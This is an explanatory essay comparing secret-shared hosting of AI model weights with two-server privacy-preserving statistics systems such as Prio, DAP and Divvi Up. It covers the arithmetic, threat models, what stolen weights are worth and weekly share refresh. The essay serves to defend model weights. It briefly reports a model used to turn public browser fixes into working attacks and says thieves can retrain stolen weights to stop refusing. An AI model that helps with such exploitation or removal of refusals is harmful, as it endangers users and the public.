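# Splitting model weights between servers compared with privacy-preserving statistics systems

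## How two servers can work on a secret that neither can see

Secret sharing is a cryptographic method for storing or processing information so that no single party can read it. A program turns the information into several random-looking pieces, called secret shares, and gives each one to a different party. Combining all the shares recovers the secret, but any smaller set reveals nothing about it. If the parties compute with their shares and learn only the agreed result, this is called secure multi-party computation (MPC).

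Since 2020, phones and web browsers have reported statistics by splitting each device's answer between two servers under separate management. Each server adds up the pieces it holds, and only the totals are combined. Researchers have proposed splitting AI models in the same way. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever has them can run the model and modify it. A developer (the owner) who rents machines from another organisation (the host) normally has to put the weights on those machines. If the owner could split the weights between two hosts, neither would have the model. The statistics systems have run for years but split model hosting has hardly been used, so it matters how much of the experience with those systems applies to it.

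### Splitting a number

A device can split the secret number 42 between two servers using arithmetic modulo 97, which keeps only the remainder after division by 97, so every result lies between 0 and 96. The device picks a random number in that range, say 71, and sends it to server A. It then computes the difference, 42 − 71 = −29, which is 68 modulo 97, and sends 68 to server B. Anyone holding both shares can add them to recover the secret, since 71 + 68 = 139, which is 42 modulo 97.

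Server B sees only 68. The secret could be 10 if A holds 39, or 90 if A holds 22. Each of the 97 possible secrets fits exactly one value of A's share, and the device chose that share at random with all 97 values equally likely, so seeing 68 does not make any secret more likely than another. More computing power would not help B, which is a stronger guarantee than ordinary encryption gives.

The servers can add secrets without communicating. Suppose a second device has the secret 15 and splits it into 30 for A and 82 for B. Server A adds its two shares and gets 101, or 4 modulo 97. Server B gets 150, or 53. These results add up to 57, which is 42 + 15. The servers can multiply a secret by a publicly known number in the same way, with each multiplying its own share. To multiply two secrets, they have to exchange messages, because the product (71 + 68) × (30 + 82) contains the terms 71 × 82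 and 68 × 30, each of which needs one number from A and one from B. They also have to disguise those messages so as not to reveal their shares. Computing totals requires only addition, but neural networks multiply in every layer.

Real systems use a far larger modulus than 97, since a total of 97 or more would wrap around and come out wrong. They also take shortcuts. In the COVID-19 system that Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) describes, a phone reports a list of numbers but sends one of the two servers only a 32-byte random seed, from which that server generates its entire list of shares. This saves a good deal of bandwidth but makes the guarantee slightly weaker in theory, because secrecy from the other server now depends on the generator being unpredictable rather than on a counting argument alone.

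### What the servers must not do

This protection fails once anyone holds both 71 and 68. Cryptographers therefore assume that the servers are non-colluding, meaning that they never pool their shares. Besides a conspiracy between the operators, this assumption has to rule out a court order for both to hand over their data, an intruder who breaks into both servers, and a careless backup that copies both shares to one place.

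*Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (Geoghegan, 2022) puts the assumption in organisational terms: no single organisation controls both servers. That is necessary but not quite enough. The draft internet standard for these statistics systems is the Distributed Aggregation Protocol, or DAP. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) points out that two operators can share their data by accident as well as on purpose, and that two honest operators who store unencrypted shares with the same cloud company have in effect given that company everything. The arithmetic doesn't prevent this, and it can't be detected from the published totals, which are the same whether or not the servers share data.

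What an attacker can do depends on how many servers it controls and whether those servers follow the protocol. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but studies everything it receives. A malicious party may deviate from it by sending false numbers, dropping messages or crafting them to draw out information. In the example above, a semi-honest server B reports its subtotal of 53. A malicious server B could report 60 instead, and nobody would notice that the resulting total of 64 was wrong. The devices' answers would still be secret.

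The same distinction applies to DAP's security goals. An attacker who controls one of the two servers, the party that receives the results and some of the devices should learn nothing about the other devices' answers beyond the total, even if the attacker breaks the protocol's rules. But both servers must be honest for the total to be correct. Most private AI systems in the research literature offer weaker guarantees. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) audited 62 systems for running transformers, the network design behind today's language models, under cryptographic protection. They classed 55 as secure only against semi-honest parties and 4 as secure against malicious ones, and could not classify the other 3.

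### A measurement's way through DAP

DAP has four roles. The devices are Clients, and the two servers are Aggregators. One Aggregator, the Leader, coordinates the work, and the other, the Helper, assists. The Collector is the party that wants the statistic. A task specifies what the devices will measure, who plays each role, and the minimum number of reports that may go into one result.

Suppose a browser maker wants to know which of four page layouts its users choose, and one user has chosen the third. The browser writes this as the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and splits each number into two shares. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the Aggregators check that the list contains a single 1 and otherwise only 0s, without showing them where the 1 is. The proof can't ensure that the answer is true, so a user who chose the third layout can still claim the first. The browser then encrypts one set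 of shares with the Leader's public key and the other with the Helper's, and attaches a random identifier and a timestamp. The whole package is called a report.

The browser uploads the report to the Leader, including the half meant for the Helper, which the Leader has no key to decrypt. The Leader sorts incoming reports into jobs and forwards the Helper's halves. Each Aggregator decrypts its own shares, and the two exchange short messages to check the proof, learning only whether the list is valid. They discard invalid reports. They also discard any report whose identifier they have seen before, because counting somebody's report twice could expose that person's answer. Each Aggregator adds the remaining shares to its running subtotal for the batch (the set of reports that will make up one result). It then no longer needs the individual shares.

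The Collector requests the batch, which might cover the last hour or the last ten million reports. The Aggregators check that the batch is large enough and that nobody has collected it before. Each then encrypts its subtotal for the Collector. The Collector decrypts the two subtotals and adds them to get four counts, one for each layout.

One organisation may play more than one role. For example, the Collector can run one of the Aggregators. It then sees the final totals and one half of every report, but never the other half. Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues published draft 20 of the protocol on 21 October 2026. It was still an Internet-Draft, a working document that its authors can change and that lapses after six months, not a finished standard.

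### The two deployments

The older of the two systems used as evidence here predates DAP. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google built Exposure Notifications, which warned phone users that they had been near an infected person. Health authorities wanted figures such as the number of warnings phones were displaying, without learning who had received one. In 2020 the two companies worked with three American organisations to collect these figures by secret sharing, using Prio, a scheme that Dan Boneh and Henry Corrigan-Gibbs had invented at Stanford in 2017.

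Five organisations did this work in the United States. Apple and Google each ran a server that received the encrypted reports from their own phones, checked that a genuine device had sent them, removed details such as the internet address, and forwarded the halves. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit that runs the web certificate service Let's Encrypt, ran one aggregation server. The National Cancer Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health, ran the other. The MITRE Corporation added the two subtotals and showed the results to the health authorities. The phones also randomised their answers slightly before splitting them, to provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a result can depend on any one person's data.

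The partners put one aggregation server on Amazon Web Services and the other on Google Cloud Platform so that, as Geoghegan explains, nobody could reassemble the shares. By June 2021, ISRG had aggregated more than two billion device metrics from eleven states and Washington, D.C. The reports stopped when Apple and Google shut down Exposure Notifications on 18 September 2023, according to Wehealth's *Exposure Notifications*.

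ISRG used what it had learned to build a general service, Divvi Up, and its engineers helped write DAP. In October 2023, *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox* (Pitman, 2023) announced that a deployment for Mozilla's browser was being prepared. Divvi Up would run one Aggregator, and Mozilla would run the other and combine the subtotals. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* explains that Firefox reported how long pages took to load but not which pages, because a list of pages is a browsing history. Its engineers therefore could not tell when a particular site had suddenly become slow. To get that information without collecting browsing histories, Mozilla needed a second operator that it did not control. In 2026, Firefox's main source code, viewable on Searchfox, contained a DAP client that splits a measurement and encrypts one share for the Leader and one for the Helper.

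*Production Multi-Party Computation via DAP*, a June 2026 talk by two ISRG engineers (Geoghegan and Jones, 2026), gives figures for Divvi Up as a whole: 4.5 billion reports in total, more than three years of continuous production operation, and bursts of 450 million reports a week. These figures are not for Firefox alone. The talk's abstract names Firefox as one of several applications, and the Firefox deployment was still in preparation in October 2023, less than three years before the talk. The figures measure volume and uptime, so they cannot show whether the operators kept the shares apart.

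### The same arrangement with a model's weights

The owner of a model can split its weights the same way the device split its 42. The owner first turns each weight into a whole number, because modular arithmetic uses whole numbers. In units of one sixteenth, for example, a weight of 0.75 becomes 12. The owner then splits the 12 into two shares that add up to 12 modulo 97, such as 50 and 59, and sends one to each of two hosts. After doing this for every weight, the owner can leave the computation to the hosts.

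The user turns the query into numbers and splits those into shares too. The hosts then work through the network layer by layer. Each host can do additions on its own, but the two must exchange disguised messages to multiply a secret weight by a secret input or to apply the nonlinear functions between layers. At the end, each host sends its share of the answer to the user, who adds the two shares together. The hosts therefore have the same roles as the Leader and the Helper, and the user has the Collector's role but also supplies a secret input.

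*SPRINT* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026) describes a system close to this, but keeps most of the model public. The owner starts from a large public model and trains only a small add-on, called an adapter, on private data. The owner secret-shares the adapter between two servers, and users secret-share their queries. The servers keep the public part, about 99% of the parameters, in plain form, and can multiply by those numbers without exchanging anything. The test model was RoBERTa, a transformer that sorts text into categories and is tiny by current standards. The design makes sense for a company that only needs to keep the adapter secret. A developer whose whole model is secret would have to secret-share every parameter, so *SPRINT* is much stronger evidence for the arrangement of parties than for its use at that scale.

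### Hidden from whom?

Papers on running models under encryption or on secret shares usually call this "private inference". The term covers three different aims, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

Many systems hide prompts from the servers' operators. A hospital, for example, might want to query a model about a patient without the operator reading the notes. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) has the user split the input between two non-colluding servers. This resembles the arrangement above, but the aim is to protect the prompt rather than the weights. By default, the model's parameters are treated as public, and each server may hold a full copy. Ma, Li and Schmid note that their technique also works on secret-shared weights.

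Other systems let a company run its proprietary model for customers while hiding the weights from them, usually while keeping the customers' inputs private as well. In *EncFormer* (2026), the client supplies the input and the server supplies the model. In *ENSI* (2025), the server holds the weights and the protocol keeps them from the client. *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference* (Zhao and Fang, 2026) also lets a client run sensitive inputs without acquiring the weights. In these designs, the provider's machine ordinarily holds the weights in the clear, so a thief who breaks into it can steal the model.

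The remaining aim, hiding weights from the hosts, is the subject here. It is the only aim that corresponds to the statistics systems, in which the servers that do the work must not see the secret.

The term "model privacy" can be misleading, because Das and colleagues define it as hiding the server's weights from the client. They count 49 of their 62 systems as protecting both the input and the model, but this does not mean that all 49 hide the weights from the host. They class 43 of the 62 as two-party or client-server designs, where the server is usually the party that supplied the weights. They define no separate category for systems that hide the weights from the host.

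What is kept secret sometimes depends more on the deployment than on the protocol. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a single server compute on data it cannot decrypt. According to the paper, whether that server holds the model in encrypted form depends on whether a third-party owner is willing to let the server see it. Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025), in *SLIP-SEC*, also want to protect a language model's weights, in their case when its owner moves part of the computation to less secure machines, such as devices outside the data centre. Their method divides the work between trusted and less trusted machines instead of spreading shares over several hosts.

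### Does anyone run such a service?

Searches of the web and of research preprints in late 2026 found no production service that uses secret sharing to hide a large model's weights from all of its hosts. The searches did not check vendors one by one, and a company could run such a service without advertising it, so one may still exist.

The search results suggest that commercial effort has gone into hardware enclaves, processors that encrypt their own memory and produce evidence of how they are configured. Phala's *Confidential LLMs* describes a production hosting service for large models that uses enclaves and aims to keep the operator of the machines out. A model owner who uses an enclave trusts the chip's maker instead of a second, independent host. Nillion's *Fission*, a 2025 protocol for distributed private inference with public code, is closer to the two-server approach, but it is a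 published protocol rather than a service that hides weights from its hosts.

The gap is unsurprising given past research. In the audit by Das and colleagues, the largest model that ran under conventional cryptographic protection has 13 billion parameters. That record was set in 2024 and still stood in 2026, by which time public models had passed a trillion parameters. Das and colleagues exclude a 70-billion-parameter result because it encrypts only part of the computation, and a 16.4-billion-parameter model because only a fraction of it is active at a time. Their record covers private inference of every kind, so within the audit the record for hiding weights from hosts can be no higher.

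## What is being protected and what a breach would cost

In both arrangements, each server holds shares, which are numbers that look random on their own. A thief who combined a matching pair of shares from a statistics system would learn one person's answer to a narrow question, while one who combined the full set from split model hosting would have the weights of a model that can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make.

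### What a report contains

In the COVID-19 system, a report was a list of 0s and 1s that encoded a phone's metrics, including the number of exposure warnings it had shown and the risk scores it had calculated. Apple and Google divided the possible values of each metric into ranges. The phone entered a 1 for the range containing its value and a 0 for every other range, then joined the lists for all its metrics end to end. Because a warning meant recent contact with an infected person, this short list contained health information, and people had to opt in before their phones sent it.

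The phone also flipped entries at random before splitting the list, but this noise would have done very little to protect people if an intruder recovered both shares. The chance of flipping an entry was 1/(e^ε + 1), where ε is a privacy parameter and a smaller ε means more noise. Apple and Google set ε to 8, which gives a chance of about 1 in 3,000. The phone would therefore have left a list of 100 entries unaltered about 97% of the time. The noise was meant to accumulate across the thousands or millions of reports in a total, so the privacy of a single report depended almost entirely on the servers keeping their shares apart.

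Apple's and Google's servers also protected the data by stripping identifying details from each report before forwarding it, and they kept no copies. An intruder in both aggregation servers would have found anonymous lists and needed another source to connect them to people. In DAP, the Leader can see the address a report came from unless a relay hides it. Mozilla has worked on one such relay system, Oblivious HTTP, alongside DAP.

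Other reports vary in how much they reveal. Geoghegan's examples of typical measurements are button clicks and server response times. Pitman mentions how often Firefox users visit different web pages, which would help engineers decide what to fix but could invade privacy. Mozilla's *Privacy-Preserving Attribution* describes a way to measure advertising in which a website specifies certain ads and the browser prepares a report about them. ISRG also planned to test Poplar, a scheme that finds the most common web addresses among many users. A Poplar report contains an entire address, which can reveal much more than a yes-or-no answer.

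Sometimes the sender's identity is the sensitive part of a report. *Bringing Privacy-respecting Telemetry to Human Rights Defenders* describes Horizontal, one of the first organisations to use Divvi Up's service, which wanted usage statistics about people who may have good reason to fear their own governments. A count of button presses is harmless in most apps, but here a report traced to a particular person would reveal that they used the software.

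Few of these reports would interest a thief who wanted money. A single page-loading time is worth nothing, and a criminal would need a great many reports, and a way to link them to names, to have anything to sell. The total harm still grows with the number of reports exposed, and Divvi Up has handled billions. The harm is also uneven, because a violent partner, an employer or a police force may want one particular person's report, and the damage to that person does not depend on its sale price.

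### What frontier weights are worth

Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are expensive to train. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Developers seldom publish such figures, but outsiders can estimate how much computation a model's training took. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its estimates for two models from the summer of 2025, which it marks as speculative, are 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, about 3 and 24 times the GPT-4 figure.

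At GPT-4's cost per operation, GPT-5 would have cost about $245 million and Grok 4 about $1.9 billion. Cheaper chips would reduce those sums, while salaries and failed experiments would add to them. This rough calculation puts the cost of a 2025 frontier model between the low hundreds of millions of dollars and a few billion.

The income at stake can be much larger than what the owner spent on training. Suppose a developer earns $60 billion a year from its models. A thief could not take all of that, because it would come from a series of models along with the data centres, contracts and reputation behind them. The owner still has the original but loses exclusivity, because someone else can now sell the same model or use it without paying. If a stolen copy took away 5% of the developer's income for four months, the loss would be $1 billion.

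Misuse of a stolen model adds harm beyond the owner's financial losses. A company that hosts its own model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. A thief who runs a copy privately escapes this monitoring and can retrain the model until it stops refusing. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together. RAND put the price of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) in 2024. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

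Models that anyone can download give some idea of what unsupervised use can lead to. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which one of these, GLM 5.3, was used to turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack needed a single click from the victim, and the cost was around $1,000. GLM 5.3 was not a frontier model, so a thief with frontier weights could probably do more.

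### Who would try to steal them

RAND interviewed 32 experts and sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the category with the same number.

| Category | Comparable effort | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
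| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with access | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, with state resources | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

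The plausible threats to most reports are in the first three rows of the table, since learning which page layout a Firefox user prefers is not worth $1 billion. A state might want to identify dissidents from their reports, but seizing a phone is often cheaper. Model weights could justify a more expensive attack. An OC4 operation's entire budget is about 13% of what GPT-4 cost to train, and RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 such operations a year.

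If model weights are split between two hosts, each host might be able to keep out a criminal gang, yet both might fall to the same intelligence agency. The agency would have to break in twice, but the second break-in could cost much less than the first. RAND points out that state attackers reuse the tools they build, so one more operation costs far less than developing the capability. Reuse would be easier if both hosts ran the same software.

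RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024. It intended the levels to fit AI companies' voluntary policies, because these promised stronger security for more capable models but did not yet contain concrete security plans. Later work has kept the scale and tried to work out how to reach its top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is the first revision of a standard for data centres that could plausibly withstand an OC5 attack. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who was also first author on the RAND report, proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

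*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the five attacker categories unchanged and applies them to a different secret, the techniques and know-how that make models better. This knowledge can leak through a conversation, a visible screen or a departing employee. Splitting the weights does not protect this knowledge, so a rival with enough computing power could learn the methods and train a similar model without accessing either host. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques that produced them.

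### How the losses differ

A breach of a statistics system is usually partial. An intruder who recovers both shares of 1% of the reports learns only those answers. The harm is spread over many people, most of whom lose little, and the organisations that ran the servers may suffer only embarrassment.

Stolen model weights are valuable mainly as a complete set. A thief with both shares of only a tenth of the weights can't run the model, though a skilled thief with most of the layers might be able to train replacements for the rest. The loss falls first on a single owner, but misuse of the model can also harm people who never dealt with that owner.

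Model weights also take longer to steal because they are larger. Geoghegan's team expected batches of reports to run to hundreds of megabytes, whereas RAND describes frontier weights as reaching terabytes. Over a connection limited to one megabyte per second, copying out 300 megabytes would take five minutes, and two terabytes would take about 23 days. RAND therefore includes hardware limits on outgoing data at SL4, although the experts it consulted disagreed sharply about how well these limits work. Two hosts computing on shares exchange messages throughout every query, so they would have to exempt the link between them, but they could still limit traffic to everywhere else.

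Nobody can revoke a leaked model or a leaked COVID-19 exposure warning the way a company revokes a password, but the systems differ in how well they recover from a leak. Geoghegan and colleagues designed the COVID-19 system so that they could withdraw a server's encryption key. If someone stole the key, phones could encrypt later reports with a new one, so the theft would expose only earlier reports, which describe past events.

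Anyone with a copy of a stolen model can keep using it to answer new questions, and the owner can't alter the weights on somebody else's machine. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing news reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Owners can demand that hosting companies take copies down. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, considers model size relevant to whether such demands succeed, since large models are more likely to need commercial data centres. The owner of a frontier model therefore has some leverage over a thief who rents machines, but very little over a state that owns them.

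### How fast a stolen model loses its value

The claim that weights are extremely valuable holds only for a limited time, because several developers publish open-weight models that anyone can download. Once one of these is as good as a stolen model, businesses have no reason to deal with the thief. The time open models take to catch up therefore roughly measures how long a stolen copy keeps its commercial value.

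*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones on an index of model ability. For each open model, Raschka looked for the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score and counted the days between the two releases. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. Someone who had stolen Fable 5.1 on its release day would have had about two months before anyone could download a model with the same score for free.

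That is near the short end of the estimates. The gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, and by 3 December it was 93 days. For a buyer unwilling to use a Chinese model, the best open alternative was Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even unintentionally, so the longer figure may be more accurate for unfamiliar work.

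Four months is a reasonable central estimate, within a range of about two to ten. The model's value may fall steeply once another model matches it. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charged half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 for a model that scored 55 on an independent index, against 58 for Opus. A thief selling access to an older model would have to compete with that price, and customers would also risk legal trouble.

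The cost of making an equivalent model falls more slowly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate still holds, a model that cost $200 million in computation to train would cost about $70 million a year later and $25 million after two years, before any savings from cheaper chips. This replacement cost is the better measure for a rival that wants to build on the stolen model and has no suitable open one to start from. For most buyers, it stops mattering much sooner, once they can download a suitable model for free.

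These estimates start from a model's public release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so someone who steals a model during internal testing also gets the months before its release. Each set of weights loses value quickly, but the owner keeps replacing its best model and so nearly always has a newer set worth stealing. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI development, argues that customers still pay for the most capable closed models because these keep making more valuable tasks possible.

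The danger from misuse changes on a different timeline, because a criminal needs a model that is good enough for one particular task. An open model with the same average score as the stolen one may be worse at that task, which would keep the stolen copy more useful for longer. If the open model is just as good at the task, the theft adds little danger, though a criminal could still misuse either model.

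The rate also depends on how quickly defenders can respond. The Firefox attacks worked only on browsers that had not received the fixes, so each attack lost its value as users updated. As defenders get better models, they can find and fix more of the flaws that an older stolen model would exploit. The danger from biological weapons may fade more slowly. If a model can give someone workable instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, those instructions will still work after a better model comes out, and developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than updating a browser.

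## How long the shares must be kept apart

A statistics service can run for years without holding any one secret for long, because the servers no longer need a report once they have added it to a total. A model's hosts need its weights for every query, so both sets of shares exist for as long as the model is in service. A thief could therefore copy one host's shares this year and the other host's shares next year and have a matching pair, unless the hosts changed the shares in between.

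### The short life of a report

How long the servers store a report depends on the statistic. For simple counts, the Aggregators can check and add each report soon after it arrives. With Poplar, the scheme for finding common web addresses, the Leader has to store the reports until the Collector chooses which addresses to test for.

Geoghegan and colleagues point out that after adding a report to its subtotal, an Aggregator needs to keep only the subtotal, a note of whether the Collector has received the batch, and the identifiers it uses to refuse duplicates. Each identifier is 16 random bytes and contains nothing about the answer. At 100 million reports a week, the load in a cost estimate by Geoghegan and Jones, the identifiers add up to 1.6 gigabytes a week. An Aggregator that runs short of space can discard the oldest identifiers, provided it then refuses any report it can no longer check.

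An intruder who copied both subtotals at this stage would learn the total for the batch so far. That could reveal a lot if the batch contained only three or four reports, but very little once it contained thousands.

A task can also have a fixed time interval. When the interval ends, the draft allows the Aggregators to delete everything they hold for the task but doesn't require it. They should first give the Collector time to fetch the last batches. A phone can't check whether the Aggregators deleted the data. If an operator archived decrypted shares to help with debugging, those shares would have to stay secret for as long as the archive existed.

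If the operators delete promptly, the two halves of a report both exist for only hours or days. Divvi Up has run continuously for three years, but its operators have therefore not had to keep any one pair of shares apart for that long. A split model would require something closer to that. The long-lived secrets in these systems are the Aggregators' private keys, which an operator can replace.

### How long a model stays in service

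Anthropic publishes the retirement dates of its Claude models in *Model deprecations*, and Microsoft publishes a schedule for the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud. The table below gives the time from each model's version date to its retirement date.

| Model | Version date | Retirement date | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
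| Claude Haiku 3.5 | October 2024 | February 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 on Azure | April 2025 | October 2026 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| GPT-4o on Azure | May 2024 | October 2026 | 29 |

Retirement doesn't always take a model off the servers. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company formally retired that model on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request. OpenAI (2026) reports that it withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, restored it after users objected, and then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 while leaving it available to developers. If two hosts held the shares of such a model, both would have to keep them until the last product using it closed.

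A model's weights usually still exist after the service running it ends. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. OpenAI defines "shutdown" as the point when a model no longer accepts requests through its standard interface for developers, but this definition doesn't specify what happens to the weights.

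An owner who wants an archive can store the original weights offline, so the hosts can erase their shares when the service ends. On this evidence, a pair of hosts would hold a model's shares for 1 to 2.5 years, or longer if they also ran the model during internal testing. Three years is a cautious figure for estimating the risk.

### The risk over three years

Suppose each host has a 5% chance each year that someone will copy its shares, and that thefts at the two hosts are independent. Nobody has measured these rates, so the figures here are only illustrative. Over three years, the chance of at least one theft at a given host is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. The chance that both hosts' shares are stolen over the same period is (1 − 0.95³)², about 2%.

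This risk grows faster than the elapsed time because the thief must succeed twice. It is 0.25% after one year, 2% after three and 16% after ten. The risk is only about 0.03% in the first four months, when a stolen model keeps most of its commercial value.

The hosts can reduce the 2% risk by replacing their shares every week with new random ones for the same weights (share refresh). A thief then needs both hosts' shares from the same week. Each host has about a 0.1% chance of a theft in any given week, so the chance of thefts at both in the same week is about one in a million. Over the 156 weeks in three years, the total chance is about 0.015%.

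The calculation assumes that a theft happens in a single moment, but real intruders often stay. If each one stays for ten weeks and copies every new set of shares, two intruders can overlap even if they arrived more than two months apart. This raises the risk with weekly refresh to about 0.3%. Refresh protects a secret only if the operators also find and remove intruders.

Some events expose both sets of shares at once, such as a flaw in software that both hosts run, or a contractor with access to both. If the chance of such an event is 0.5% a year, the chance over three years is 1 − 0.995³, or about 1.5%. Refreshing the shares doesn't reduce this risk, because the thief gets both shares from the same week.

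| How the thief gets both shares | Shares never change | Weekly refresh |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate thefts, each over in a moment | 2% | 0.015% |
| Two separate intruders who each stay ten weeks | 2% | 0.3% |
| One event that exposes both hosts | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Weekly refresh lowers the combined risk from momentary thefts and the shared event from about 3.5% to 1.5%. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared event, so refreshing daily would barely reduce it further. The hosts would do better to work on removing whatever they have in common.

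At the same rates, a report is much safer. If both of its shares exist for only one day, the chance that separate thieves copy both that day is about 1 in 50 million. Over three years of daily batches, the chance of losing at least one day's reports this way is about 0.002%. Deleting shares promptly therefore protects a statistics system about as well as a daily refresh would protect a model.

### How share refresh works

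Ostrovsky and Yung (1991), in *How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, considered a virus that moves through a network. It controls only some of the machines at any moment, but over time it may have controlled every one. Operators detect infected machines about as fast as the virus spreads and restart them from a clean copy of the software. Ordinary secret sharing fails against this attacker, who can collect the shares one machine at a time.

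In their solution, the servers create a fresh sharing of the number zero and add it to their existing shares. This leaves the secret unchanged but gives each server a new random number. Baron, El Defrawy and colleagues, in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks, Revisited*, credit the 1991 paper with the first scheme of this type. In 1995, Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, in *Proactive Secret Sharing*, developed it into a practical protocol that runs on a schedule. They give the example of a secret that has to last five years. If the servers refresh their shares weekly, an attacker has one week instead of five years to break into enough of them.

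The weight from the earlier example illustrates the steps. The owner turned it into the number 12, then split that into 50 for host A and 59 for host B. All arithmetic is modulo 97.

1. Host A picks a random number, say 31, and sends it to host B over an encrypted connection.
2. Host A adds 31 to its share and gets 81. Host B subtracts 31 from its share and gets 28. The two adjustments, +31 and −31, are a sharing of zero.
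3. Both hosts erase their old shares, and both erase the 31.

The new shares still add up to the secret, since 81 + 28 = 109, which is 12 modulo 97. A thief who copied A's share before the refresh and B's share after it has 50 and 28, which add up to 78. That is the secret minus a random number the thief doesn't know, so every possible weight remains equally likely.

In the protocol by Herzberg and colleagues, every server contributes its own sharing of zero, so a single server with a predictable random number generator doesn't spoil the refresh. The protocol also works for more than two servers, using a method that Adi Shamir invented in 1979. The secret is the value of a random polynomial f at zero, and server i holds f(i) as its share. To refresh, each server j picks a random polynomial δⱼ with δⱼ(0) = 0 and sends the value δⱼ(i) to server i. With n servers and arithmetic modulo a prime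 q, server i then computes

new share = old share + δ₁(i) + δ₂(i) + … + δₙ(i) (mod q).

All the added polynomials are zero at zero, so the secret stays where it was.

#### What the servers have to erase

Both hosts must erase their old shares. Otherwise, an intruder who reached A this year and B next year could obtain this year's shares from both. Ostrovsky and Yung consider it impossible to protect against a moving attacker without erasure. The servers must also erase the random numbers. A thief who has the mismatched shares 50 and 28 and then finds the random number 31 can compute 50 + 28 + 31 = 109, which gives the secret, 12.

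A server must generate new random numbers after its operators remove an intruder. If it generated a year's supply in advance, an intruder could copy it all and predict every later refresh. Ostrovsky and Yung therefore require that someone who inspected a machine before its restart cannot predict the random numbers it will use afterwards.

The keys for the encrypted connection need replacing as well, because an intruder who copied them could read later refresh messages. In the 1995 protocol, each server regularly creates a new key pair and announces the public half, signed with its old key. An intruder who has left but kept the old key could sign a false announcement. But the real server would still send its own, so everyone would see two different announcements with valid signatures and know the key was stolen.

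#### A break-in during the refresh

An intruder inside host A during the refresh can see the old share (50), the random number (31) and the new share (81). The old share can be combined with the one B held last week to recover the secret, and the new share with the one B will hold this week. Herzberg and colleagues therefore count a server compromised during a refresh as compromised in both periods. To keep the secret, B has to be free of intruders for two weeks instead of one.

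The intruder doesn't need to stay until the refresh ends, because anyone who has the 50 and sees the 31 can add them to get the 81. Hosts should therefore keep the refresh short and check for intruders before it starts.

#### The limits of two servers

An attacker who controls a server can also make it distribute a "sharing of zero" that adds up to, say, 5, which would change the secret and could make it unrecoverable. In the full 1995 protocol, each server publishes values that let the others check its contribution without seeing it, and the honest servers can restore a share that one of them has lost. These protections require fewer than half of the servers to be compromised in any period, so a two-server system can't tolerate even one compromised server. Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues (2016) studied the problem without assuming that most servers are honest, in *Proactive Secret Sharing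 with a Dishonest Majority*.

The two-host refresh keeps the weights secret as long as both hosts follow the steps and no thief gets both shares from the same period. A host could still ruin the shares, but this is less serious for a model than for most long-lived secrets. The owner still has the original weights and can split them again, so the sabotage causes an outage rather than a permanent loss.

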